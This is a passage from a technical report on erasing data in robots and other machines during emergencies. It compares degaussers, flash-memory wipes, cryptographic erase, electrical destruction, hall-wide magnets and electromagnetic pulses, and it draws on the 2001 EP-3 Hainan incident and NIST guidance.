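Electromagnetic degaussers must be able to verify their own field strength and must alert the operator if they fail to reach their peak. One listed model, the HD-5T, has an internal sensor that displays the field strength for each cycle, according to the *HD 5T Degausser Product Sheet*. This confirms that the machine produced a strong field, but how well the disk is erased also depends on its coercivity. An electromagnetic machine must be able to process at least 40 storage devices an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and a permanent-magnet machine at least 100, or one every 36 seconds.

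A degausser also needs its own emergency stop. The NSA refers to ISO 13850, the same standard that governs the red button on a robot, and adds that the control must be within half a metre of where disks go in. Machines that do not run on electricity may be exempt. The stop protects the operator from moving parts but cannot restore data that the field has already erased.

The July 2026 edition of the NSA's product list requires users to deform a disk's platters even after erasing them with an approved degausser. It approves the machines only for disks made in 2024 or earlier, and it excludes disks that use heat-assisted recording. According to the manual, any laptop disk made after 2005 could be a hybrid drive, which combines platters with flash memory. Its circuit board needs separate treatment because the magnet erases only the platters.

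### Disks that are too strong to degauss

Manufacturers have an incentive to make disks harder to erase. Smaller magnetic grains allow more data per square inch, but ordinary warmth can flip a small grain's magnetization. Manufacturers can prevent this by using a material with higher coercivity, such as an iron-platinum alloy, but the drive's own head is then too weak to write on it.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording uses a laser to write to disks with high coercivity. The laser heats a tiny spot on the disk above its Curie temperature, at which the material loses its permanent magnetism. As the spot cools, a modest field from the head sets the direction of the grains, and within moments their high coercivity locks them in place. Erasing the disk at room temperature takes a stronger field, because the grains' coercivity is still high.

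Wang and colleagues put the coercivity of conventional disks at about 5,000 oersteds. For heat-assisted disks, they give a range of 10,000 to 100,000 oersteds, with 40,000 to 60,000 as a typical example. The table compares these values with the fields degaussers produce.

| Storage or machine | Coercivity to overcome (oersteds) | Field produced (gauss) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic tape used to test the HD-5T | 2,800 | |
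| Conventional hard disk | About 5,000 | |
| Older model on the NSA list | | 20,000 |
| Minimum for a new NSA evaluation | | 30,000 |
| Heat-assisted hard disk | Often 40,000–60,000 | |
| Superconducting magnet in the Seagate patent | | More than 50,000, preferably 70,000 |

A 30,000-gauss degausser would probably leave much of the data on a typical heat-assisted disk intact. Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a superconducting magnet, whose coils carry very large currents without resistance but must be kept extremely cold. It could erase a disk in 1 to 10 seconds. But the energy in a magnetic field grows with the square of the field strength, so at 7 tesla the field in the small chamber from the earlier calculation would contain about 7,300 joules.

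The second remedy is to heat the disk to between 400 and 500°C with an oven or a laser. The pattern disappears as the disk cools, even without a magnet. Since other parts of the drive might melt at that temperature, Wang and colleagues also suggest heating it to about 200°C while applying a field of 10,000 to 20,000 oersteds. Their patent does not show that anyone has built such a machine. In the NSA manual, incineration above 670°C is the only approved way to sanitise these disks. An owner can recognise them by the laser notice on the label, but a bystander is unlikely to read it in an emergency.

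### The spy plane on Hainan

The closest real precedent for an emergency magnetic wipe began after a US Navy crew failed to erase anything properly. On 1 April 2001, their EP-3E surveillance plane was flying over the South China Sea with 24 people aboard when a Chinese fighter approached it three times. On the third approach, the fighter hit a propeller and broke in half, killing its pilot. The American plane rolled almost upside down and fell about 14,000 feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained full control. He ordered the crew to prepare to bail out, then to prepare for a water landing, but finally flew to a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan.

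The plane carried classified information on paper, tapes, disks and hard drives. About 40 minutes passed between the collision and the landing, according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). A crew member told the outlet that only about 20 minutes remained when the crew started destroying the material. They had no shredder, so they tore up paper by hand. They also stretched cassette tapes until they snapped, and dropped laptops and stamped on them.

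The EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team, a joint Navy and NSA group, investigated the incident and completed its report in July 2001. The Intercept published it in 2017 as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*. The report describes the plane's fire axe as a dull hatchet about 16 inches long. Crew members used it on three laptops and probably destroyed one hard drive. They threw that laptop and one other out of a hatch, but the third stayed on the plane, and its drive survived. They also smashed screens and control panels, which were fragile and within reach, but the tuners and signal processors behind them survived.

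Some of the effort made matters worse. Someone used a metal box of cryptographic material as a hammer, and it burst open, scattering contents that the crew then had to gather up. People rushing to clear documents from the cockpit also destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists while the pilots were trying to land a badly damaged plane.

The investigators later tried to reproduce the damage. They threw a computer of the same type to the floor from about five feet, once and then four more times. They pushed a laptop off a table and had someone weighing 180 to 200 pounds stamp on it until it broke into pieces. They swapped in fresh hard disks between stages to see which blows did the most damage. They could not rule out data recovery for any of the three types of computer.

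Software would not have been fast enough either. Crews of the RC-135, another American surveillance plane, could start a program that overwrote the disks, but the assessment team found that it took about three hours. That is more than four times as long as the EP-3 stayed in the air after the collision. Other units relied on cruder methods. Air Force special-operations crews planned to shoot their laptops' hard drives with a pistol, and Marines carried thermite grenades, which burn hot enough to melt metal.

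Investigators disagreed about how much better the crew could have done. The assessment team concluded that there had been enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the plane, and it blamed the loss mainly on poor training. Only one of the 24 had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, and eight had received no such training. Navy investigators in a separate inquiry, described in CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, found no fault with the crew's performance and stressed that they had very little time and were probably still in shock. Both findings can be true, because forty minutes is enough for a practised crew with a list of what to destroy, but this crew had neither and spent part of the time putting on parachutes.

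The plane's secrets that depended on encryption keys were much better protected. The crew cleared the memory of the cryptographic devices, and within 15 hours of the landing the US military had replaced all the affected keys except a worldwide one for GPS. The assessment team rated the damage to encryption equipment and methods as low because the designers had assumed that adversaries would obtain devices. The team recommended the same approach for other data and called encrypted laptops a promising direction.

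### Georgia Tech's magnets

Researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute worked with the defence contractor L-3 Communications for three years on equipment to erase magnetic storage aboard aircraft in an emergency. Georgia Tech's *Fail-Safe Techniques Erase Magnetic Storage Media* describes the prototypes. The data had to be unrecoverable even by someone with unlimited time and money. Existing commercial degaussers were too weak, too heavy or unable to meet air-safety rules.

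The equipment had to be light enough for an aircraft and work without the aircraft's electrical system. It also had to be mechanically simple, release no flames or harmful gases, and guard against accidental use. The team burned diskettes with thermite, crushed drives in presses and tried to destroy the storage with chemicals. Heat was dangerous, and data could remain on diskettes even after they had been very hot. Machine Design reports that the team considered none of these methods safe or practical in an aircraft, so magnets were the remaining option.

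To find out how strong the magnets had to be, the researchers bought small commercial drives, cut up the platters and exposed the pieces to different fields. They then examined each piece with a magnetic force microscope, which moves a tiny magnetic tip over a surface and maps the forces on it. The map shows a regular pattern on a disk with data, and the researchers wanted to see only random magnetisation. This is much better evidence of erasure than a drive that fails to start, because the microscope can detect the pattern directly, without a working head or servo data.

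The magnetic field had to pass through the metal housings of some drives. The team used an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, with cobalt-alloy pole pieces to concentrate the field, and used software to search for the best shape. The fields were comparable to those in medical MRI scanners, and the magnets weighed up to 125 pounds.

The designs also needed a way to move the storage through the field. For removable media such as tapes, a crew member inserted the cartridge into a motorised mechanism that pushed it past the magnets. For some other media, the crew member had to twist a knob and pull the drive out of its enclosure and through the field. Each design required several deliberate steps so that nobody could erase a mission's recordings by accidentally pressing a switch. Slowing the operator down a little makes sense because a false trip of a degausser destroys the data and the disk,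 whereas a false trip of an emergency stop usually only wastes some time.

Georgia Tech reported successfully erasing VHS tapes, floppy disks, data cassettes and small hard drives. It left large computer drives in thick steel cases for a final phase. The evidence for erasure is good, but there is little evidence about how the equipment performs in practice, and nothing in Georgia Tech's account shows that a crew ever used it in an emergency.

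Such a device would have solved part of the problem on the EP-3. A permanent-magnet machine working at the minimum speed the NSA now requires can erase 33 disks in 20 minutes, and the plane carried six portable computers. But the crew would still have had to bring each disk or tape to the machine. They stored one laptop undamaged in the galley because they expected to land in the water, and they left behind a tape with 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications.

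### Fitting a degausser into a robot

The 125-pound magnet would be very hard to use on a robot. It weighs two and a half times the maximum load of Agility's Digit 5, and the robot's motors and sensors would need shielding from the field. A smaller magnet might be enough for a single small disk, but it would have to withstand falls and a warm casing, which the NSA says permanently weaken such magnets.

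A capacitor-discharge unit could be lighter, but if it charges only when the alarm goes off, a thief can prevent the wipe by pulling out the battery within the first few seconds. If it stays charged all the time, the stored energy could injure any technician who opens the robot. Either way, the coil has to surround the disk closely because the field weakens rapidly with distance.

The trigger is even harder to design because Georgia Tech's protection against accidents relied on a trained operator standing at the device, and a captured robot has nobody on board to twist a knob. An engineer would have to replace the operator's deliberate steps with an electrical signal that bypasses the robot's main computer, which an intruder may control.

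## Erasing flash memory, the storage most robots carry

Most current robots carry flash memory rather than a magnetic disk, so a degausser has nothing to erase. Flash memory has no moving parts, so it withstands walking and falling well. Owners can still wipe it, sometimes in less than a second, but the wipe can fail without any visible sign.

### Storage in current robots

Many robots run on Jetson modules, small computers from the chip company NVIDIA. The Jetson AGX Orin has 64 gigabytes of built-in flash. The smaller Orin NX has no built-in storage and uses a separate solid-state drive (SSD), a set of flash chips with its own controller. The newer Jetson Thor also works with SSDs, and its developer kit has room for one terabyte, according to NVIDIA.

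A robot can have several computers, and a complete wipe has to reach every computer and memory card that holds sensitive data. Unitree's H2 Plus humanoid has a Jetson Thor module and two Intel computers. AgiBot's *1.3 On-board Computer* lists three computers in the X2 Ultra humanoid, one of them an Orin NX with 512 gigabytes of storage. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Core I/O* describes an add-on computer for the four-legged robot Spot, with a 512-gigabyte SSD and a memory card slot.

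A failed drive may also be unable to carry out an erase command, even though its chips still hold the data. Clearpath Robotics' *Mini ITX* warns that some of the company's robot computers contain an SSD that could fail permanently without a software update.

### How a flash cell holds its charge

A flash cell is a transistor (a tiny electrical switch) with an extra conductor, called the floating gate, sealed inside its insulation. To write data, the chip applies a high voltage that drives electrons through the insulation onto the floating gate. Few of them can escape without that voltage, so the cell keeps its data when the power is off.

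The trapped electrons change the transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on, and the chip reads the cell by testing this threshold. *Error Characterization, Mitigation, and Recovery in Flash Memory Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) explains that a cell needs two distinguishable threshold levels to store one bit and four to store two. Many newer chips trap the electrons in an insulating layer instead of a conductor but work on the same principle.

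A steady magnetic field pushes an electron only while it moves, and always sideways, so it cannot give the electron the energy to escape. The field also acts on the electron's own magnetism, but very weakly. In electronvolts (eV), the usual unit for single particles, the energy in a field of 3 tesla is:

E = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ eV per tesla × 3 tesla ≈ 0.00017 eV

An electron needs about 3.2 electronvolts to get over the barrier that the insulation presents, roughly 18,000 times as much.

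### Flash chips in a degausser

A degausser's changing field could in theory harm a flash chip in another way, by inducing strong currents in its metal layers. Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested this in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011). They wrote a recognisable pattern to seven flash chips, including types that store one, two and three bits per cell. They put the chips in a degausser that could thoroughly erase the hard disks of the time. It applied a rotating field of 14,000 gauss in the plane of the chips and an alternating field of 8,000 gauss at right angles to them. All the data remained intact.

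The stronger of these fields was less than half the 30,000 gauss that the NSA now requires of new degaussers, so the test does not rule out damage from a stronger pulse. But even if a pulse damaged a chip's wiring, that damage would not remove the charge from the cells. Wei and colleagues also tested bare chips, not complete drives. A drive might well stop working after degaussing, but as with a hard disk, that would not prove that the data were gone.

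In the July 2025 draft of their NIST guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn organisations never to rely on degaussing alone to erase flash memory. They give a degaussed SSD as an example of a wipe that probably failed.

Unlike flash, magnetoresistive memory (MRAM) stores data magnetically. It is used in some industrial and automotive electronics. Its specification permits an external field about 20 times stronger than a hard disk's does, according to *Impact of external magnetic fields on STT-MRAM* (2024). A degausser might erase MRAM, but the flash in the same robot would still hold its data.

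### Clear, purge and destroy

Chandramouli and Hibbard sort wipes by how much effort someone would need to recover the data. A "clear" protects against a person who reads the drive through its normal connection. A "purge" also defeats state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and may leave the drive reusable. "Destroying" a drive gives the same protection as a purge and leaves it unable to store data again. A clear may be enough for a stolen household robot, but a robot that a foreign army could capture needs at least a purge.

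The final guidelines, published on 26 September 2025, replaced a 2014 edition. They cover cryptographic erase more fully than the old edition did, but refer readers to specifications such as the engineering standard IEEE 2883 for the details of other techniques (NIST, 2025).

### Why overwriting misses data

The simplest way to clear a drive is to fill it with meaningless data. On a hard disk, this normally overwrites the old data, but an SSD usually writes the new data to a different physical location.

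Writing to flash can only change ones to zeros. To change them back, the chip has to erase a whole block, which in the drives Wei and colleagues studied typically contained 64 to 256 pages of data. When a robot updates its map of a building, the drive's controller therefore writes the new version to an empty page and records the new address. The old version stays on the drive until the controller erases the block that holds it. Blocks also wear out, some after about 5,000 erasures, so the controller spreads writes across the whole drive, which is called wear levelling.

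The solid-state drives (SSDs) contained 6 to 25 per cent more flash than their advertised capacity, and ordinary software cannot address this spare area. Wei and colleagues created 1,000 small files on an SSD, took the drive apart and found up to 16 old copies of some of them. Their equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

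Overwriting the entire drive twice removed all the data in most of the tests, but on one drive about one gigabyte survived 20 passes. Four drives were so slow at writing in random order that a single pass took at least 58 hours. Chandramouli and Hibbard now discourage the old habit of overwriting many times, because it adds very little protection.

Erasing individual files worked much worse. Wei and colleagues tried 13 published methods and some commercial software, and none was reliable. On the SSDs, between 4 and 75 per cent of the files' contents remained. Overwriting a drive's free space 100 times also left most of the deleted data behind. A robot that overwrites its camera footage may therefore still store much of it.

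Modern operating systems can use a command called TRIM to mark deleted data as no longer needed, so that the drive's controller can erase them sooner. *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) reports that, in tests on 16 SSDs, nearly all deleted data were recoverable without TRIM. With it, up to 27 per cent of blocks were still recoverable, depending on the controller. An owner therefore shouldn't rely on TRIM to wipe a drive.

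### Erasing every block

The drive's own controller can reach the spare area. A block erase command makes the controller apply a strong voltage to each block in turn, pulling the electrons off all its floating gates. Chandramouli and Hibbard class this as a purge technique if the drive supports it through a dedicated, standardised command.

With plausible figures for a modern drive, blocks of 16 megabytes that each take 5 milliseconds to erase, and 32 erasures at a time, a terabyte takes:

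(10¹² bytes ÷ 16 million bytes) × 0.005 seconds ÷ 32 ≈ 10 seconds

Erasure could leave traces of the old data, because the voltage in an erased cell may depend slightly on what the cell held before. Wei and colleagues suggest that cells that store a single bit may need more than one erasure. Recovering data from these traces would take far more skill than reading an unerased chip.

A faulty erase command is the more serious risk. The standard for block erase was still a draft in 2011, and none of the 12 drives that Wei and colleagues collected supported it. Eight supported an older built-in erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check the result. Of the other seven, only four erased reliably. Two had a bug and usually erased only the first small unit of data, though they returned an error message. The last drive returned a success message but left all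 its data in place, and a computer could still open the files.

These results come from a few old drives, and manufacturers may have improved since, but an owner still cannot see what the controller does. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, checking that the wipe completed without errors, from validation, deciding whether the data can still be recovered. They consider it unnecessary to inspect a drive's contents after every clear or purge unless the organisation requires it. However, a check of status alone would have missed the failure on the drive that falsely reported success.

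A robot's manufacturer can test whether erasure works by wiping sample drives, taking them apart and reading the chips, as Wei and colleagues did. If 20 out of 20 drives pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, about 300 drives must pass without a failure. The manufacturer also has to repeat the tests when the drive's software changes.

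### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erase avoids the search for old copies by making all of them unreadable at once. The robot encrypts its data before storing them, and the wipe destroys only the key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need this long to try them all:

2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 11 trillion years

This assumes that the encryption has no weakness and that the key is truly random. The encrypted data remain on the chips, so a thief can keep them for decades in case someone finds a way to break the encryption, a risk that block erase does not carry.

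The key must not survive in flash. If the robot keeps it in an ordinary file, destroying it means overwriting a single file, which failed in the 2011 tests. Self-encrypting drives reduce this problem because their controller can directly address the place where the key is stored. Chandramouli and Hibbard trust software encryption less because it often keeps keys where other programs can reach them. They advise combining it with another method unless the owner is confident that every copy of the key will be gone.

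Spot's add-on computer encrypts its SSD with LUKS, the usual disk-encryption software for Linux. LUKS normally keeps the data key in a header on the same disk, protected by a second secret such as a password. Overwriting the header could leave an older copy in a spare block, and anyone who also had the password could use that copy to decrypt the data.

A secure chip, a small separate processor that holds keys in its own memory and resists probing, can solve this problem. The chip stores a second key that encrypts the data key, and the SSD holds the data key only in encrypted form. When the chip destroys its key, every copy of the data key becomes useless, including leftover copies in spare blocks. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept destroying either key as cryptographic erase. If the chip has its own electrical input for the wipe signal, an intruder who controls the main computer cannot block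 the command.

While the robot is running, though, the computer's RAM may also hold a working copy of the data key. Wei and colleagues cite "cold boot" attacks, in which researchers recovered data from memory chips after the power was off. The wipe should therefore clear the key from RAM too, then switch off the computer once the robot is in a posture it can hold without power.

Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out cryptographic erase if the owner stored sensitive data and then turned on encryption without wiping the drive first, because unencrypted copies could remain in the spare area. A robot maker should therefore turn on encryption at the factory, before the drive stores any camera images.

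Encrypting different data with different keys allows a partial wipe. Spot's add-on computer keeps its system files on a read-only part of the disk, separate from users' data and applications, according to Boston Dynamics' *CORE I/O Documentation*. If a humanoid had one key for its recordings and another for its balance software, its owner could destroy the recordings while the robot was still standing. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer to wipe the whole device where possible, because sensitive data may have been stored outside the intended area.

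Cryptographic erase is also the hardest method to verify. One of the drives that Wei and colleagues examined erased its key in less than a second, but they could not confirm the erasure even by taking the drive apart. Encrypted data look the same whether or not a copy of the key survives somewhere. Swanson and Wei (2010) proposed a design called SAFE to make erasure both fast and verifiable. The drive destroys the key, erases every block, and then enters a state in which an inspector can dismantle it and confirm that the blocks are empty. This sequence is probably the best one for a robot, because destroying the key protects the data almost immediately, and erasing the blocks then removes the encrypted data if the power lasts.

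### Drives that burn out their own chips

Some specialist drives can send a damaging current through their own memory chips. This is attractive for a robot that might be captured, because it doesn't depend on encryption and leaves nothing to reuse. But it is easy to do badly, because the thin wires connecting a chip burn out long before its memory cells get hot.

A gold connecting wire 2 millimetres long and 0.025 millimetres thick has a mass of about 0.019 milligrams. Heating it from room temperature and melting it takes roughly 0.004 joules. A piece of silicon 10 millimetres square and 0.1 millimetres thick has a mass of about 23 milligrams, and heating it by 1,000°C takes:

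E = 0.023 grams × 0.8 joules per gram per °C × 1,000°C ≈ 19 joules

That is nearly 5,000 times as much energy. If the wires melt first, no more current reaches the silicon and the drive appears dead, but a laboratory might be able to attach new wires and read the cells. A well-designed drive has to deliver its energy to the memory cells, and a modern package may contain eight or more layers of silicon.

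Chandramouli and Hibbard count a drive as destroyed only if even the best laboratories cannot recover its data. They say that shooting a hole through a drive, as the American aircrews planned to do with their laptops, may leave some data accessible. They also advise against shredding or pulverising storage for all but the least sensitive data, because denser chips leave more data in each fragment. If a piece of silicon 10 millimetres square stores 128 gigabytes, a fragment 2 millimetres square still contains about 5 gigabytes, although reading it would be extremely difficult.

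Only a laboratory examination of the chips can confirm that electrical destruction works, and each test destroys a drive. Burning out chips inside a robot can also start a fire, particularly near a lithium battery. Since cryptographic erase followed by block erase protects the same data without heat, electrical destruction makes most sense as a last layer of protection for military robots.

### Time, energy and a missing battery

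The table compares the methods for a one-terabyte drive, assuming it writes a gigabyte per second and uses 5 watts. Overwriting also needs the main computer, so its figure includes a Jetson Thor at 40 watts, the lowest setting NVIDIA lists.

| Method | Time | Energy | What can survive | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting once | 17 minutes | 45,000 joules | Old copies in the spare area | Reading the drive back, which misses the spare area |
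| Block erase | 10 seconds | 50 joules | Any block that a faulty command skips | Taking sample drives apart |
| Cryptographic erase | Less than 1 second | Less than 5 joules | All the encrypted data and any other copy of the key | Reviewing the design, since the chips show nothing |
| Electrical destruction | Depends on the design | At least 19 joules per layer of silicon | Cells in a chip that lost only its wiring | Examining the chips in a laboratory |

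These amounts of energy are small for a robot with a battery. The H2 Plus battery stores 0.972 kilowatt-hours, or about 3.5 million joules, so a complete overwrite would use little more than 1 per cent of a full charge. But the battery has a quick release, and if a thief removes it, the wipe can use only the energy stored elsewhere in the robot.

A capacitor could supply that energy. One with a capacitance of 1 farad, discharging from 5 to 3 volts, provides:

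E = ½ × 1 × (5² − 3²) = 8 joules

This is enough for a cryptographic erase. A block erase would take seven such capacitors, which could still fit in a humanoid's chest, whereas overwriting would take more than 5,000. The capacitors also need far less energy than a degausser's capacitors do.

### When the power fails halfway

If the power fails after five minutes of overwriting, about 300 gigabytes of a one-terabyte drive are gone and the rest is untouched. If the software works through the drive in order, the files that survive are the ones that happen to be stored in the part it hasn't reached.

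A power cut can leave a block erase unfinished. Erasing flash takes a relatively long time, which makes it more vulnerable to power cuts, according to *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives* (2018). A power cut can also disrupt the controller's record of where each piece of data is. The drive may then be unreadable through its normal connection, but anyone who removes the chips could still recover data from the blocks that had not been erased.

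A well-designed controller resumes an interrupted wipe when the power returns. Before erasing anything, it writes a marker to permanent memory to record that a wipe has begun. At every start, it checks for this marker before allowing access to the data. If it finds the marker, it continues the wipe, and it removes the marker only after erasing the last block. NVMe SSDs that support the sanitize command behave in much the same way. Nobody can cancel the operation once it has started, and it continues after a power cut.

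A robot needs the same protection across all its computers. If one computer finishes its wipe but another loses power before finishing, the second computer's start-up software must have a record that the command applied to the whole robot. The software should also keep the motors disabled, because a half-erased robot may have lost the settings that limit its speed or force.

Resuming the erasure on restart only works if someone switches the drive on. A careful thief would leave it off and read the chips directly, as Wei and colleagues did with their $1,000 equipment. This is the strongest practical reason to destroy the encryption key first. If the power fails a second later, the chips still hold nearly all the data, but only in encrypted form.

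### Copies outside the robot

Even a perfect wipe erases only the storage inside the robot, and inspection robots are often built to send data elsewhere. ANYbotics' *ANYmal Gen. D* describes a four-legged robot that uploads its measurements directly to the customer's systems, where they may end up in backups that the robot's owner does not control.

A backup of the key can also undo a cryptographic erase. If the owner keeps a spare key in case the robot fails, anyone who obtains both that key and the robot's chips can read the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against trusting the method on backed-up devices unless the organisation knows exactly how and where it has kept the keys. For data in cloud storage, destroying the key may be the only practical way to erase it, since the customer can't access the physical drives.

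The manufacturer's copies of the robot's software also survive a wipe, and some of that software is public. The H2 Plus, for example, supports GR00T, a family of open AI models from NVIDIA that others can download. A wipe is more useful for data that exist only on that robot, such as recent recordings, a map of someone's home or a model the owner has trained privately.

Passwords and access keys are different because the owner can cancel them on the company's servers without touching the robot, so a thief cannot use them there even if the wipe failed. The US military used the same approach when it replaced its encryption keys after the Hainan landing.

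## Using a magnetic field or electromagnetic pulse on many robots at once

A single large magnet would not wipe fifty robots in one hall. Most robots store their data in flash memory, which the magnet would not erase. Even if the robots used hard disks, the magnet would erase only the disks right next to it, while endangering people much farther away. An electromagnetic pulse has a longer reach, but it damages circuits unpredictably and is not a reliable way to wipe or stop a robot.

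### How quickly a magnetic field weakens

Every magnet has two poles, and from far away their effects nearly cancel. Once the distance is large compared with the magnet, the field therefore falls with the cube of the distance:

B = B₀ × (r₀ ÷ r)³

Here B₀ is the field at a known distance r₀ from the magnet's centre, and B is the field at distance r. Doubling the distance reduces the field to an eighth. The table starts from 3 tesla at 10 centimetres because 3 tesla (30,000 gauss) is the minimum the NSA accepts from a new degausser.

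| Distance | Field | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 tesla | The NSA's minimum for a new degausser |
| 18 cm | 0.5 tesla | The coercivity of a conventional hard disk |
| 1 m | 3 millitesla | Less than 1 per cent of that coercivity |
| 1.8 m | 0.5 millitesla | The traditional limit for people with pacemakers near MRI scanners |
| 10 m | 3 microtesla | Roughly a fifteenth of the Earth's field |

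At 18 centimetres the field only equals the disk's coercivity, and reliable erasure requires a considerably stronger field. People with pacemakers would have to stay ten times as far away, so the zone that is dangerous to them has a thousand times the volume of the zone where the magnet might erase anything.

The starting figure of 3 tesla at 10 centimetres is also optimistic. A ball of neodymium alloy strong enough to produce that field would have a radius of about 15 centimetres, so the point 10 centimetres from its centre would be inside the magnet. An electromagnet could do better, but to produce 3 tesla at 10 metres it would have to be a million times as strong as one that produces it at 10 centimetres.

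### Filling a whole hall

Alternatively, the company could build a coil around the hall, with the robots inside it. A hall of 10 by 10 by 3 metres has a volume of 300 cubic metres. The formula used earlier for a single disk gives the energy of a 3-tesla field that fills it:

E = B²V ÷ 2μ₀ = 3² × 300 ÷ (2 × 1.257 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.1 billion joules

The electricity comes to about 300 kilowatt-hours, enough to charge some 300 humanoid batteries like the H2 Plus's. It is easy to buy but much harder to deliver quickly. A pulse of 50 milliseconds, typical of a capacitor-discharge degausser, would need an average power of about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. The field would also push the coil outwards with about 35 times atmospheric pressure.

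A superconducting coil with a 10-kilowatt supply would take about 30 hours to build up the field, which is too slow for an emergency. The company could leave the field on permanently, but then the robots could not work in the hall.

### People, loose steel and other equipment

Many hospital MRI scanners have a field of 3 tesla. Hospitals screen everyone who enters the scanner room because such a field can disturb a pacemaker and pull or twist implants that contain magnetic steel. A sudden pulse is dangerous even to people without implants, because a changing field induces currents in the body. A field that rises to 3 tesla in 25 milliseconds changes by 120 tesla per second. For changes that last this long, MRI designers stay below roughly 20 tesla per second, because higher rates make patients' nerves fire. Everyone would have to leave the hall before the pulse, and if there is time for that,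 there is probably time to wipe the robots individually.

Loose steel is another hazard. A uniform field turns a steel object without pulling it anywhere, but near the edges of the coil the field changes from place to place. Where it changes by 1 tesla per metre, the pull on a fully magnetised piece of steel, compared with its weight, is:

pull ÷ weight = M × G ÷ (ρ × g) = 1.7 × 10⁶ × 1 ÷ (7,850 × 9.81) ≈ 22

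M is the magnetisation of the steel, G is the change in the field per metre, and ρ is the density of steel. If a pull of this strength lasted the full 50 milliseconds, a spanner on a workbench would reach about 11 metres per second. The robots contain steel too, so the field could drag them or tip them over.

Much weaker fields can interfere with a robot's sensors. Many robots measure the angles of their joints with small magnets, and a false reading could make a motor push a limb the wrong way. Laskov (2026), in *Attack on a robot’s hands*, describes how Binbin Zhang and colleagues could make a robot drop or crush objects by placing small magnetic tags near its magnetic touch sensors. They tested this on a small robotic arm and on the Unitree G1 humanoid. A hall-sized magnet too weak to erase distant disks might still make the robots containing them behave dangerously.

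### How an electromagnetic pulse differs

An electromagnetic pulse is closer to what people tend to imagine as a device that stops robots from afar, but no known pulse device works as neatly as the one President Trump has described. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we'll have a little gear" to stop a robot.

Degaussing takes a field strong enough to turn magnetic grains. A pulse harms a machine by driving currents through its wires, which takes a field that changes very quickly. The most powerful pulses come from nuclear explosions at high altitude. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, a report written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describe the fastest part of such a pulse. It often peaks within a few nanoseconds and lasts about a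 microsecond. Its electric field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, so even a wire 10 centimetres long can pick up:

V = 50,000 volts per metre × 0.1 metres = 5,000 volts

Modern chips run on a few volts. The magnetic part of the same pulse, however, is weak. In a radio wave, the magnetic field equals the electric field divided by the speed of light:

B = 50,000 ÷ (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 0.00017 tesla, or 1.7 gauss

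The pulse's magnetic field is about 3,000 times weaker than the coercivity of a conventional hard disk, the field needed to demagnetize it. A pulse could therefore burn out a hard disk's electronics or a solid-state drive's controller but leave the data readable in a laboratory.

Metal also affects the two kinds of field very differently. Engineers describe how far a field penetrates a conductor by its skin depth, the distance over which the field falls to about 37 per cent:

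δ = 1 ÷ √(π × f × μ × σ)

Here f is the frequency, μ is the metal's magnetic permeability and σ is its conductivity. In aluminium, the skin depth is about 27 millimetres at 10 hertz, which is roughly the frequency of a 50-millisecond degausser pulse. At 10 megahertz, a frequency typical of the fast nuclear pulse, it is about 0.027 millimetres. An aluminium shell 1 millimetre thick therefore barely weakens the degausser's field but blocks the fast pulse almost completely if it has no gaps.

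A robot's shell has many gaps, including its joints, camera openings and charging socket. According to Savage and colleagues, openings and cables usually matter more than the metal's thickness, and even a seam between two bolted plates can let some of the pulse through.

### Why the damage is hard to predict

The voltage a pulse induces in a wire depends on the wire's length, its direction and how well the surrounding structure shields it. Longer wires generally pick up more, which is why Savage and colleagues worry most about equipment connected to power lines and communication cables. They expect a pulse to affect only a small fraction of the cars on the road, because cars have short cables and metal bodies. They say a wristwatch is much too small to be affected.

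A mobile robot, like a car, has short cables, but many humanoids have plastic covers that provide no shielding. A robot's Wi-Fi antenna is designed to pick up radio waves, so the pulse is likely to enter there. A robot at its charging station is probably more vulnerable than one walking around, because the charger connects it to the building's wiring. The same pulse could therefore destroy one robot, restart a second and leave a third unaffected, even if all three are the same model.

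A pulse may also do more damage if the robot is switched on. Even a pulse with too little energy to destroy a component can open a path for current from the robot's battery. Savage and colleagues compare this with a known effect of radiation on chips. Many digital circuits have pairs of transistors connected across the power supply, with only one of each pair switched on at a time. If radiation switches on both, the supply short-circuits through them and can burn them out. Savage and colleagues recommend laboratory tests whenever such failures matter, because they are very hard to predict.

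The large-scale evidence is old, because nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon above a modern city's electronics. The American Starfish test in 1962 had only minor effects in Hawaii, but the explosion was fairly far away and the islands had little of today's sensitive equipment. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, published laboratory tests of grid equipment. EDTF (2019), a US military-led task force on electromagnetic threats, reviewed that work and objected to the low failure rates EPRI had found for protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty power lines. A robot's owner has little chance of predicting what a pulse would do to a mixed fleet when specialists cannot agree on how often it would break a standard relay.

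### A damaged robot may keep moving

Savage and colleagues distinguish permanent damage from upset, a temporary disruption that may last a moment or require a restart. Upset is a poor way to stop a robot because a watchdog, like the one on Lenz and colleagues' telepresence robot, may soon restart it. Savage and colleagues recommend such watchdogs for equipment that must withstand a pulse.

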